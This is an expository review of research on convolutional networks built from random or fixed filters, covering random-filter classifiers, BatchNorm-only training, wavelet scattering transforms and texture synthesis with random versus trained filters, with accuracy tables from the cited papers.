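*Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (Xue and Roshan, 2018) provides a more direct comparison. Its network draws up to 100,000 random filters, records only whether each response is positive or negative, and averages the results over the image to get one number per filter. Any later layers are depthwise, so each filter processes a single feature map instead of all of them. A linear classifier then learns from these numbers.

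On STL-10, which has 5,000 training images in ten categories, this network performed about as well as modern networks trained without altered copies of the images, and better than one of them. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it scored 76.4%, lower than the trained networks did, since they could use the extra labels to improve all their filters. Xue and Roshan chose the filter size and number of layers by test accuracy, which somewhat inflates their network's scores.

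"Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations" compares random and trained layers on CIFAR-10. A network with six random layers under a trained convolutional classifier reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same architecture with every layer trained.

The categories probably matter too. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, as Caron and colleagues point out. Texture and color may be enough to tell a ship from a frog, but seldom enough to tell two similar terriers apart.

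Xue and Roshan's results also show that random networks gain more from width than from depth. Accuracy kept rising as they added filters, but a second layer of 5×5 filters lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 76.4% to 70.1%.

### Training only the scale and shift

A trained readout can only use information that survives all the random layers. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, kept all the filters random but allowed a small amount of learning after every layer.

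Their method relies on batch normalization, a standard step in modern networks. For each feature map, it subtracts the mean response μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, both calculated over a small batch of images. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Frankle and colleagues froze all other parameters at their random starting values, including those in the final classification layer. The trainable parameters made up at most 0.64% of the total in the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.27% in the ImageNet ones. The networks were ResNets, which add the input of each block of layers to its output, making it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers.

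Each feature map has only two trained numbers, a scale γ and a shift β, but they can change its output a good deal because a ReLU follows. Suppose the normalized responses at three positions are 1, 0 and −1. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the ReLU outputs 1, 0, 0. With γ = −1 and β = 0, it outputs 0, 0, 1, so the map marks the places where the opposite pattern occurs. With γ = 1 and β = 1, it outputs 2, 1, 0, which preserves differences that the ReLU would otherwise have erased. Setting both to 0 makes the map zero everywhere.

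| Network with only γ and β trained | Dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 layers | CIFAR-10 | 48% |
| 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% |
| 866 layers | CIFAR-10 | 82% |
| 14 layers, 32 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | 73% |
| 50 layers | ImageNet, top-5 | 17% |
| 200 layers | ImageNet, top-5 | 32% |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses, so chance on ImageNet is 0.5%. For comparison, the 110-layer network reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10 with all its weights trained. Depth helped more than width in this experiment, where a 434-layer network beat the wide 14-layer one by 7 points with about the same number of trainable values.

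When Frankle and colleagues also trained the output layer, the ImageNet scores improved, and the best network reached 57% top-5 and 32% top-1, the usual measure, which counts only the first guess. Training the output layer alone gave the 200-layer network 2.7% top-5. A trained output layer is therefore nearly useless on a very deep random network unless training can also adjust the feature maps in between, in which case the same random filters support a fair amount of recognition.

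To test whether any small set of trainable numbers would work as well as γ and β, Frankle and colleagues instead trained two randomly chosen weights per feature map. Accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower on CIFAR-10, and top-5 accuracy on ImageNet never exceeded 4%. γ and β seem to help partly by discarding feature maps. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the γ values ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% after ordinary training, and setting such values to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. Random filters still limited accuracy, since small ResNets with a similar number of weights, all of them trained, were as much as 5 to 10 points more accurate.

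### Learned combinations of random filters

A 1×1 convolution gives more control than scaling each feature map, because it replaces each map with a learned weighted sum of all the maps at each position. Only the larger, spatial filters combine values from different pixels. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze the spatial filters at random values and trained everything else.

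The effect of freezing spatial filters depended on the order of the layers. ResNet-50 and similar designs have a 1×1 convolution after each spatial one, and freezing their spatial filters lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 8 points on ImageNet. ResNet-18 has no such layer after its spatial filters, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 35 points.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Convolution is linear, so a weighted sum of two feature maps equals the map that a weighted sum of the two filters would produce. Take the random filter (0.3, −1.1) and a second one, (0.8, 0.4). Then

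1.2 × (0.3, −1.1) + 0.8 × (0.8, 0.4) = (1, −1)

Adding 1.2 times the first map to 0.8 times the second therefore gives exactly the output of the edge detector (1, −1), although neither random filter is an edge detector. Two independent filters are enough to build any two-pixel filter, while building an arbitrary 3×3 filter on one input map takes nine.

Normalization and ReLU often come between the two convolutions, and the equality then no longer holds exactly. Gavrikov and Keuper removed these intermediate steps in a modified ResNet-18 and varied how many random filters fed each 1×1 convolution:

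| Spatial filters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random, no added combinations | 37.85% |
| Random, combined, 1× as many filters | 61.28% |
| Random, combined, 8× | 71.30% |
| Random, combined, 64× | 72.46% |
| Ordinary network, fully trained | 72.60% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the last two are effectively equal. Larger filters need more combinations because they have more weights (81 for a 9×9 filter). Trained 9×9 filters also vary mostly near their centers, while sums of random filters vary evenly throughout and remained visibly less sharp.

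Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, reached a similar conclusion by applying nine random 3×3 filters to every input map and training only the 1×1 convolutions. These networks came close to fully trained ones on CIFAR and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Networks with trained spatial filters and random 1×1 convolutions did far worse. However, the comparison is uneven because the 1×1 convolutions have many more weights. In a layer with 256 outputs, each input map has 81 spatial weights and 2,304 1×1 weights.

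In control experiments, using the same nine random filters on every input map lowered accuracy sharply, even though combinations of those nine can in principle produce any 3×3 filter. The ability to produce any filter therefore does not by itself explain why random filters work, and variety among them seems to make training easier. Filters that average their nine pixels did even worse, and filters that pass each pixel through unchanged failed completely.

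These experiments show that a good network can be built from random filters, which is a weaker claim than that random filters are good features. The modified ResNet-18 applies weighted sums of random filters to the image, and training on more than a million labeled pictures chose the weights in those sums. Training can also build a good network from random weights without changing any of them. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave every random weight a score, used only the weights with the highest scores, and let training adjust the scores. A part of a random Wide ResNet-50 selected this way matched the accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

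Ramanujan and colleagues explain why a random network should contain such a part. If a given selection of weights has a tiny probability q of performing as well as a trained network, the probability that none of S selections does is roughly (1 − q)<sup>S</sup>, which shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider because S grows very quickly with width. Finding the right selection still takes labeled images, and what the network has learned is stored in the choice of which weights to keep.

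The more recent *HalfNet* (2026) keeps individual weights random but learns the distribution they come from, and other researchers drop randomness altogether. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes an experiment on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network, in which every depthwise filter was a fixed copy of one of eight patterns and training adjusted the other weights. The network reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, about a quarter of a percentage point below the original. The eight patterns were mathematical approximations of filters from trained networks, so the result is little evidence about random filters, but it does show that a network needs few distinct spatial filters when it can learn to combine them.

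## Wavelet scattering: fixed filters in place of learned ones

Random filters match trained ones on ImageNet only when training can combine very many of them. Filters can also be designed instead of learned. The best-studied design is the scattering transform, a convolutional network whose filters are wavelets, small wave patterns that follow a formula. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, used it to classify images by training only a classifier on its output. Each step of the transform has a stated purpose, and the design is simple enough to prove results about how the output changes when the image changes.

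### Building the transform

A wavelet is a short burst of waves whose values average to zero. A sinusoid's stripes go on forever, while a wavelet's fade out after a cycle or two. Bruna and Mallat used the Morlet wavelet:

ψ(u) = C₁ · (e<sup>iu·ξ</sup> − C₂) · e<sup>−|u|²/(2σ²)</sup>

Here u is a position in the image. The factor e<sup>iu·ξ</sup> is the wave, and ξ sets its frequency and direction. The last factor is a bell curve of width σ, which makes the wave fade out. The small constant C₂ brings the wavelet's average to exactly zero, and C₁ sets its overall size. The i makes the wavelet complex, so in practice it consists of two ordinary filters, one shaped like a cosine (the real part) and one like a sine (the imaginary part), a quarter of a cycle apart.

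This formula defines the whole filter bank. Stretching the wavelet to J sizes, each twice as wide as the last, and rotating each one to L angles gives J × L filters.

The transform first convolves the image with each wavelet, which gives a pair of numbers at each position, a from the real part and b from the imaginary part. It replaces the pair with its modulus, √(a² + b²), which measures how strongly the wavelet's stripes are present, whatever their exact position. It then averages the modulus over a bell-shaped window about 2<sup>J</sup> pixels wide and keeps one value for every 2<sup>J</sup> pixels.

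The modulus does the same job as the absolute value in the networks of Jarrett and colleagues, which kept responses from canceling when averaged. A wavelet's values sum to zero, so without the modulus its average response would be zero whatever the image contains. A tiny example uses the real filter (1, 0, −1, 0) and the imaginary filter (0, 1, 0, −1) on a row of pixels with the values 1, 0, −1, 0, repeated:

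| | Responses at four successive positions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Real part | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 0 |
| Imaginary part | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 0 |
| Modulus | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

The absolute value of the real part alone would be 2, 0, 2, 0, which still alternates from pixel to pixel. The modulus of a complex wavelet varies more smoothly, so averaging loses less of it. Bruna and Mallat add that the modulus is essentially the only nonlinearity that commutes with deformations of the image, preserves energy and never increases the distance between two signals.

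### Orders 0, 1 and 2

Averaging removes other information along with position. Suppose one picture has the stripes from the example everywhere, while another has stripes of twice the contrast in alternate patches and is blank in between. Away from the patch borders, the modulus is 2 throughout the first picture and switches between 4 and 0 in the second. Both average to 2 over a large window.

To recover the difference, the transform treats the modulus map as a new image and applies the wavelets to it again. A wide wavelet gives no response to the constant map and a strong one to the alternating map. A second modulus and a second averaging then turn these responses into stable numbers. The number of rounds of wavelets is a coefficient's order:

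- Order 0: S₀x = x ∗ φ<sub>J</sub>
- Order 1: S₁x = |x ∗ ψ<sub>j₁,θ₁</sub>| ∗ φ<sub>J</sub>
- Order 2: S₂x = ||x ∗ ψ<sub>j₁,θ₁</sub>| ∗ ψ<sub>j₂,θ₂</sub>| ∗ φ<sub>J</sub>, with j₁ < j₂

Here x is the image, φ<sub>J</sub> is the averaging window, and ψ<sub>j,θ</sub> is the wavelet with size j and angle θ. Order 0 is a blurred copy of the image. Order 1 measures how much striped structure a region contains at each width and angle, much like the hand-designed edge descriptors that computer vision relied on before 2012. Order 2 measures how that structure is arranged, for instance whether fine vertical stripes come in broad horizontal bands.

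The condition j₁ < j₂ saves computation by skipping coefficients that are close to zero. These coefficients are small because a modulus map varies more slowly than the wavelet response it is computed from, so it contains little detail at the scale of the first wavelet or smaller.

This leaves 1 coefficient of order 0, JL of order 1, and L² for each of the J(J−1)/2 allowed pairs of sizes. The total at each position is

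1 + JL + L²J(J−1)/2

With J = 3 scales and L = 8 orientations, a second-order scattering transform computes 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 coefficients per color channel at each position, or 651 for a color image. It keeps one position for every eight pixels in each direction, so a 224×224 photograph becomes a 28×28 grid. The output has about 3.4 times as many numbers as the input, and most of them are second-order coefficients.

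### Shifts, deformations and energy

The averaging makes the output nearly insensitive to small shifts. Stability to deformation is harder to achieve. Handwritten digits differ mainly in how writers stretch and bend them, so a useful representation should change only a little when an image is slightly deformed. It should still reflect deformation, because enough of it turns a 1 into a 7.

Bruna and Mallat quote a bound, which Mallat had proved, that covers both properties. Let τ(u) be the displacement at position u, and let x′ be the deformed image. If the displacement varies smoothly, then

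‖Sx′ − Sx‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (max|τ| / 2<sup>J</sup> + max|∇τ|)

The bars ‖·‖ denote the square root of a sum of squares, m is the highest order in use, and C is a constant. A pure shift moves every point by the same amount, so the gradient ∇τ is zero and only the first term remains. A shift of 2 pixels under a 32-pixel window contributes 2/32. For a 1% stretch, the gradient is 0.01. The bound grows with the deformation, but its actual size depends on C.

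Fourier magnitudes, the strengths of the waves that make up an image, also stay the same when the image shifts, but small deformations can change them a lot. If a picture filled with 100 fine stripes is enlarged by 1%, about 99 stripes fit in the frame. A person would hardly notice, but the magnitude that was at 100 cycles moves to 99, a separate entry in the list of magnitudes. Compared entry by entry, the two pictures differ about as much as two unrelated striped patterns. The problem lies at high frequencies, since three broad stripes would become 2.97 and their magnitude would hardly move.

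Wavelets avoid this because their bands widen in proportion to frequency. With Bruna and Mallat's settings, a wavelet that responds most strongly to 100 cycles responds at more than half strength from about 50 to 150, so frequencies of 99 and 100 cycles give nearly the same result.

The third property is conservation of energy, meaning the sum of squared values. For suitable wavelets, the energy of all the scattering coefficients, of every order, equals the energy of the image. The Morlet wavelets in the classification experiments satisfy the necessary condition only approximately. With wavelets that satisfy it exactly, Bruna and Mallat measured how the energy of Caltech-101 images divides among the orders:

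| Width of averaging window | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 76.3% | 21.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 32 pixels | 44.6% | 45.3% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| 128 pixels | 0% | 73.4% | 22.0% | 3.6% |

Wider windows blur away more of the image and leave more for the higher orders to recover. Order 0 is zero in the last row because Bruna and Mallat first set each image's mean to zero. Little energy remains beyond order 2, so most scattering networks stop there. Energy is only a rough guide to usefulness, though, since a faint detail can distinguish one object from another.

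### Digits, textures and objects

Bruna and Mallat trained two classifiers on the scattering coefficients of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One stores the average coefficients of each digit and the main directions in which examples of that digit vary, then picks the digit that best fits a new image. The other is a support vector machine. With 300 training images, the first classifier had an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 7.2% for a trained convolutional network. With all 60,000 images, the support vector machine had an error rate of 0.43%, compared with 0.53% for the convolutional network. Using coefficients only up to order 1 raised the error to 0.62%, and using Fourier magnitudes from small windows gave 0.8%. Adding order 3 coefficients improved the results only marginally.

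The texture test, CUReT, has photographs of 61 materials in varying poses and lighting, with 46 training images per material. The first classifier had an error rate of 17% on raw pixels, 1% on the Fourier power spectrum, 0.5% on scattering up to order 1 and 0.2% up to order 2. Order 2 helps because it can separate textures with the same power spectrum, which a single layer of filters with square pooling cannot do. Bruna and Mallat compared a photographed texture with a random pattern that had an identical spectrum. The two images had nearly equal order 1 coefficients but clearly different order 2 coefficients.

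Digits and textures suit the method, since most of the variation within each class comes from shifts, deformations and random texture detail. The objects in Caltech-101 and its larger successor, Caltech-256, vary in shape and appear against cluttered backgrounds. Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2013), in *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, tested a version whose second layer also applies wavelets across the angle θ₁, so that it records how responses change from one orientation to the next. A linear classifier, the only trained part, learned from 30 images per category on Caltech-101 and 60 on Caltech-256. For comparison they listed results for a convolutional network that had learned its filters from ImageNet, with a linear classifier on its first few layers:

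| Layers | Caltech-101, scattering | Caltech-101, ImageNet filters | Caltech-256, scattering | Caltech-256, ImageNet filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 44.8% | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 66.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 3 | – | 72.3% | – | 46.0% |
| 7 | – | 85.5% | – | 72.6% |

Two fixed wavelet layers did slightly better than two learned layers on Caltech-101 and 5 points worse on Caltech-256. The fixed layers also beat the 62.9% that two stages of random filters reached on Caltech-101, though the two experiments used different classifiers and image sizes. Adding a third wavelet layer did not reduce the errors, while each further learned layer did. Oyallon and colleagues concluded that the filters beyond the second layer need to be learned.

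### Scattering as the first stage of a trained network

Fixed scattering alone does poorly on ImageNet, so researchers placed learned layers on top of it. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017), one network uses J = 4, which turns a photograph into a 14×14 grid with 1,251 numbers describing a patch of roughly 16×16 pixels at each position. Three learned 1×1 convolutions process each patch separately, and only the fully connected layers at the end combine patches. A second network uses J = 3 and puts a ten-layer ResNet on the 28×28 grid.

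Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, tried to make the learned part easier to analyze. They replaced most of it with a dictionary of 2,048 learned patterns. At each position, the network approximates the vector β of scattering coefficients, which a learned convolution has first shortened to 256 numbers, as a sum of a few patterns. It does so by finding weights α, none of them negative, that minimize

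½‖Dα − β‖² + λ · Σα

where D is the dictionary. The first term rewards an accurate approximation and the second keeps most weights at zero. A classifier with two hidden layers of 4,096 units then learns from α.

The two papers give these ImageNet accuracies:

| Network | What learns from labels | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Linear classifier | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Scattering | Classifier with two hidden layers | 42.0% | 65.3% |
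| Scattering, 1×1 convolutions | Three 1×1 layers and classifier | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Scattering, dictionary | Shortening step, dictionary and classifier | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| AlexNet | Everything | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| Scattering, ten-layer ResNet | The ResNet | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Everything | 68.9% | 88.8% |

With a single dictionary, scattering therefore outperformed AlexNet. Removing the dictionary lowered accuracy by almost 16 points, while removing the shortening step lowered it by less than 2.

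Zarka and colleagues also trained the classifier on the approximation Dα instead of the weights. Only about 4% of the weights are nonzero, and the approximation error is about half the size of β. Even so, the classifier reached 79.3% top-5 accuracy, 14 points more than with the full scattering coefficients. Much of the fixed transform's output is evidently irrelevant variation among pictures of the same object, and the dictionary learns which part to discard.

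*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020), from the same group, gives the fixed and learned steps different jobs. Rectifying the wavelet responses, for instance by taking their absolute value, can separate the averages of different classes. If one class has responses of ±1 and another ±3, both average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1 and 3. Learned 1×1 convolutions and a soft threshold then reduce the variation within each class. The threshold moves every number toward zero by a fixed amount and sets any number closer to zero than that to zero, so a threshold of 1 turns 5, 0.4 and −0.7 into 4, 0 and 0. A network that alternates the two steps matched the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with fewer layers. Its spatial filters were all fixed wavelets, and it learned only how to combine the channels. Networks that learn combinations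 of random filters divide the work in a similar way.

Matching ResNet-18 is a modest goal, since ResNet-200 reached 78.3% top-1 in the 2017 comparison. *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still describes a significant gap between hybrid networks and fully trained ones.

The fixed first stage helps most when labels are scarce. Oyallon and colleagues trained a hybrid network and an ordinary one on small subsets of CIFAR-10. With 100 images in total, the hybrid reached 38.9% accuracy and the ordinary network 34.7%. With 500 images the scores were 54.7% and 46.5%, and with 1,000 they were 62.0% and 60.0%. On the full dataset, their best hybrid reached 93.1%, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary network.

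### Adjusting the wavelets

Filters can also be partly learned, by keeping them as wavelets and training their shape. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (Gauthier, Thérien and colleagues, 2021) trains four numbers for each Morlet wavelet: its width, angle, frequency and aspect ratio, which determines how elongated it is. With two sizes and eight angles, that makes 64 numbers, far fewer than a layer of free filters would need. The other trained parameters are in a linear classifier or a ResNet on top.

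On CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, training made the filters more selective for orientation, perhaps because edges matter for recognizing objects. On a set of textures, the filters became less selective and moved furthest from the standard arrangement. The adjusted transform remained about as stable to deformation as the original, and it classified better when there were few training images. When Gauthier and colleagues started from wavelets with random settings, training brought the wavelets closer to the usual evenly spaced filter bank. That bank is therefore a good starting point, though seldom the best one for a given task.

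Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, went further and let training change every weight. They built a convolutional network whose starting weights compute the scattering transform exactly, then trained it with an optional penalty for moving away from them. On DTD, a varied set of texture photographs, they compared it with two alternatives:

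| Network | 10% of the training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering, trained linear classifier | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| Same architecture, trained from random weights | 11.1% | 34.1% |
| Same architecture, trained from scattering weights | 19.3% | 43.3% |

The last two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their starting weights, so those weights account for the 9-point gap on the full dataset. The filters that began as wavelets stayed close to wavelets, while most of those that began at random did not average to zero, which a wavelet must do. On a set of material photographs that look less like textures, a network that kept the wavelets fixed and learned how to combine them overtook the fine-tuned one as the training set grew.

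*Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed scattering on small scientific datasets. The scattering coefficients were fed to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The model was trained on 1,000 images and tested on images from a different source. One task was to estimate how many pixels of a tissue image belong to cell nuclei, with test images from a different institution. The typical error was 392 pixels with scattering and 447 with the best features from large networks pretrained on photographs. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so this result doesn't clearly favor scattering. In another task, predicting household wealth in African countries from satellite images, the pretrained features had errors about a sixth smaller than scattering.

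### Does scattering explain trained networks?

Bruna and Mallat proposed the scattering transform partly as a mathematical model of why convolutional networks work. The evidence is best for the early layers. After training on ImageNet, many filters in AlexNet's first layer look like oriented wave patterns. These filters are real rather than complex, and max pooling follows them in place of a modulus. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, proved that the two operations can give nearly the same result. A wave response peaks within a short distance, so its maximum over a small neighborhood is often close to the modulus that a complex filter would give. The agreement depends on the filter's frequency and orientation and fails for some filters. They confirmed this prediction on a network of designed wavelets, so the result applies to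 trained networks only as far as their filters resemble those wavelets.

The accuracy comparisons are weaker evidence. Two fixed layers rival two learned ones on Caltech-101, and a ResNet on top of scattering is nearly as accurate as ResNet-18. These results show that a network can do without learned early filters, but not that the learned filters compute the same thing as scattering, because the layers above can compensate for a different input. The hybrid network in the ResNet comparison also had slightly more trainable weights than ResNet-18, 12.8 million against 11.7 million.

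The model falls short in its later layers. Oyallon and colleagues examined the first learned 1×1 layer in their ImageNet network and found that it mostly averages over nearby orientations, so its output changes little when a patch rotates slightly. When they rewrote the layer's coefficients as frequencies across angle and set 80% of them to zero, accuracy fell by only 2 points. A designer could have built in that kind of averaging, and *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) had already applied wavelets across angles as well as positions. That fixed transform scored 82.3% on CIFAR-10, comparable to features learned without labels but well below fully trained networks.

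No one has found a similar description for the next two learned layers, which also add accuracy. When Oyallon and colleagues reused the ImageNet network on Caltech-101, with a linear classifier on each stage, accuracy was 62.8% with raw scattering, 76.5% after the first learned layer, 80.1% after the second and 82.9% after the third.

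## Texture synthesis with random filters

Texture synthesis is a more demanding test of filter responses than classification, which shows only whether the responses differ between kinds of images. In synthesis, a program has to build a new image from the responses, so any structure they don't capture will be missing. Synthesis also needs no trained readout, so researchers can run it on an untrained network.

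A texture is an image of something like gravel, bark or knitted wool, in which all regions look similar but no two are identical. A texture model is a list of measurements, or statistics, chosen so that images with the same values look like samples of the same texture. To test a model, a program measures a photograph, then adjusts an image of random pixels until its statistics match the photograph's. If the two still look like different textures, the list lacks something that people notice.

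### Models built by hand

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace the idea to the vision scientist Bela Julesz, who conjectured in 1962 that people tell textures apart by how often each combination of brightness values occurs at N pixels in a fixed arrangement. A table of these frequencies grows quickly with N. With 16 levels of gray, a table for four pixels has 65,536 entries.

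Later models measured filter responses instead of raw pixels. Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published the best-known one in 2000, using wavelets of several sizes and angles. Their statistics include how strongly a wavelet's responses at nearby positions resemble each other, how the strengths of responses are correlated across angles and neighboring sizes, and how the phases of those responses line up. *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (2017) describes how they synthesized a large library of textures from an initial set of statistics, then checked whether each one was still needed. The final gray-scale model uses 710 numbers.

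Scattering coefficients can also serve as a texture model when the averaging window covers the whole image. With five wavelet sizes and eight angles, there are 681 coefficients of orders 0 to 2. Bruna and Mallat synthesized sound textures from these statistics. He and Hirn (2021) point out in *Texture synthesis via projection onto multiscale, multilayer statistics* that a single layer of random filters of several sizes closely parallels the older wavelet models.

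### The Gram matrix

Gatys and colleagues replaced the hand-picked list with a single rule: for every pair of feature maps in a layer, multiply the two responses at each position and average the products over the image. The table of these averages is the Gram matrix. If F<sub>im</sub> is the response of filter i at position m, and there are M positions, then

G<sub>ij</sub> = (1/M) · Σ<sub>m</sub> F<sub>im</sub> F<sub>jm</sub>

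Some papers leave out the division by M. Take two feature maps with four positions each:

| | Values | Calculation | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 with itself | (1, 0, 2, 1) | (1 + 0 + 4 + 1) / 4 | 1.5 |
| Map 2 with itself | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 | 0.5 |
| Map 1 with map 2 | | (0 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 4 | 0.5 |

Shuffling the positions of both maps together, for example to (2, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), leaves all three entries unchanged, because the same products appear in a different order. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where. Shuffling only the second map, to (1, 1, 0, 0), changes which values are paired, and the last entry drops to 0.25.

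A layer with N feature maps has N(N + 1)/2 distinct entries, since G<sub>ij</sub> equals G<sub>ji</sub>. To synthesize a texture, the program computes the Gram matrix G of the photograph and the matrix Ĝ of an image of random noise, and measures the mismatch between them:

E = Σ (G<sub>ij</sub> − Ĝ<sub>ij</sub>)² / Σ G<sub>ij</sub>²

In the example, shuffling only the second map gives a mismatch of about 0.04. Backpropagation, the method used to calculate weight changes when training a network, can also calculate how the mismatch would change with each pixel. The program adjusts the pixels to reduce the mismatch and repeats this many times, keeping the weights fixed.

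### A trained network succeeds and a random one fails

Gatys and colleagues used VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers of 3×3 filters and 5 pooling layers, trained to recognize objects in ImageNet. When they matched the Gram matrix of only the lowest layer, the result looked much like noise with the photograph's power spectrum. Matching more layers reproduced larger structures, and when they matched every layer up to the fourth pooling layer, the textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls.

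Objects can still be recognized from Gram matrices, which discard the positions of features. A linear classifier trained on the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

Gatys and colleagues then gave the VGG architecture random weights, and the synthesis failed. They concluded that trained filters were crucial.

### One layer of random filters

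A year later Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, came to the opposite conclusion. Gatys and Bethge were both among the co-authors. The network had a single convolutional layer followed by a ReLU, with no pooling. Most versions used filters 11 pixels wide and high, covering all three color channels, and either 363 or 3,267 feature maps. The versions differed in where the filters came from:

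- Fourier filters are the 121 striped wave patterns that fit an 11×11 grid. Applying each to red, green and blue separately gives 363 maps. Giving each color a weight of 1, 0 or −1 gives 27 mixtures of every pattern, or 3,267 maps.
- K-means filters are averages of similar patches, from a sample of ten million taken from ImageNet. One variant skipped a preprocessing step that evens out the frequencies, and another took patches only from the texture to be copied.
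- PCA filters are the 363 directions along which ImageNet patches vary most.
- Random filters have weights drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

Another network used random filters of eight widths: 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 23, 37 and 55 pixels. It had 128 filters of each width, for a total of 1,024 feature maps.

More feature maps generally gave better textures. The random filters did as well as the filters derived from photographs, or better. The multi-scale network beat all the single-size networks, including those with three times as many maps, on every texture, and it reproduced structures that often spanned the whole image.

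In a separate test, the group cut ten random 300×300 patches from each of ten textures and computed the distance between the Gram matrices of every pair. With raw pixels, patches from the same texture were no closer than patches from different ones. With one layer of 1,024 random filters, of one size or eight, same-texture and different-texture pairs separated about as clearly as with trained VGG. The test was fairly easy, since all ten patches of a texture came from one photograph. Matching human categories is harder. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) sorted 5,640 photographs by their Gram matrices in 12 networks trained on ImageNet. The result captured at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information in the 47 texture categories that people had assigned.

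Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also synthesized 20 textures with the multi-scale network, with a random network of 11×11 filters, and with VGG. The multi-scale samples often rivaled the VGG ones and were sometimes better, especially on brick walls, grids and scales. The group judged the samples by eye and also scored each one by how much its VGG Gram matrices differed from the original's. On the grids, the multi-scale samples scored better than the VGG samples, although the VGG method directly minimizes that score. The VGG optimization had evidently become stuck, and part of the multi-scale network's advantage was that its single layer is easier to optimize.

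That score is unreliable. Brochard, Zhang and Mallat (2022), in *Generalized Rectifier Wavelet Covariance Models For Texture Synthesis*, found that random-filter samples sometimes had the lowest score without looking much like the original. Correcting the brightness distribution of one VGG sample left it looking the same but raised its score about 2,400-fold.

The published version of the study, *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (2017), extends the claim by arguing that good textures don't require VGG's depth, pooling, or training on natural images. *Sound texture synthesis using convolutional neural networks* (2019) similarly reports that untrained networks performed as well as networks trained to recognize sounds.

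### Why the deep random network had failed

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suggested that the optimizer in the earlier experiment might have stopped too soon. Optimizers of this kind stop when a step reduces the mismatch by less than a fixed amount. If the mismatch is a very small number to begin with, every improvement is small too, and the optimizer may stop while the image is still mostly noise. To prevent this, they multiplied the mismatch by ten million.

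He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, used a different adjustment to obtain textures from a deep random VGG, weighting the layers so that none dominated the changes to the pixels. The network's own weights were not entirely arbitrary, because for each layer they drew several random sets and kept the one that gave the best reconstruction of a reference photograph.

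Both remedies change the numerical scale of the problem and leave the filters untrained, so the 2015 failure was probably an optimization failure. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also report anecdotally that some deeper random networks reproduced the original texture exactly, so those networks must have kept the information needed for synthesis.

Random weights have still failed in other texture models. *Maximum entropy methods for texture synthesis* (2019) describes replacing VGG's filters with random ones of the same mean and variance, which produced no satisfying textures. *Macrocanonical Models for Texture Synthesis* (2019) reports the same result. These models match the average response of each feature map instead of the products of pairs of maps, and the second uses only about 2,000 statistics, compared with 524,800 for the multi-scale random network. Random filters may therefore work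 only when the model uses a very large number of combinations of their responses.

### How small filters fix large patterns

An 11×11 filter covers much less area than a pebble in the test photographs, yet the synthesized pebbles came out roughly whole. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues attribute this partly to the overlap between neighboring filter positions. When the filter moves by one pixel, 110 of the 121 pixels it covers stay the same, so the responses at one position restrict what the next position can contain.

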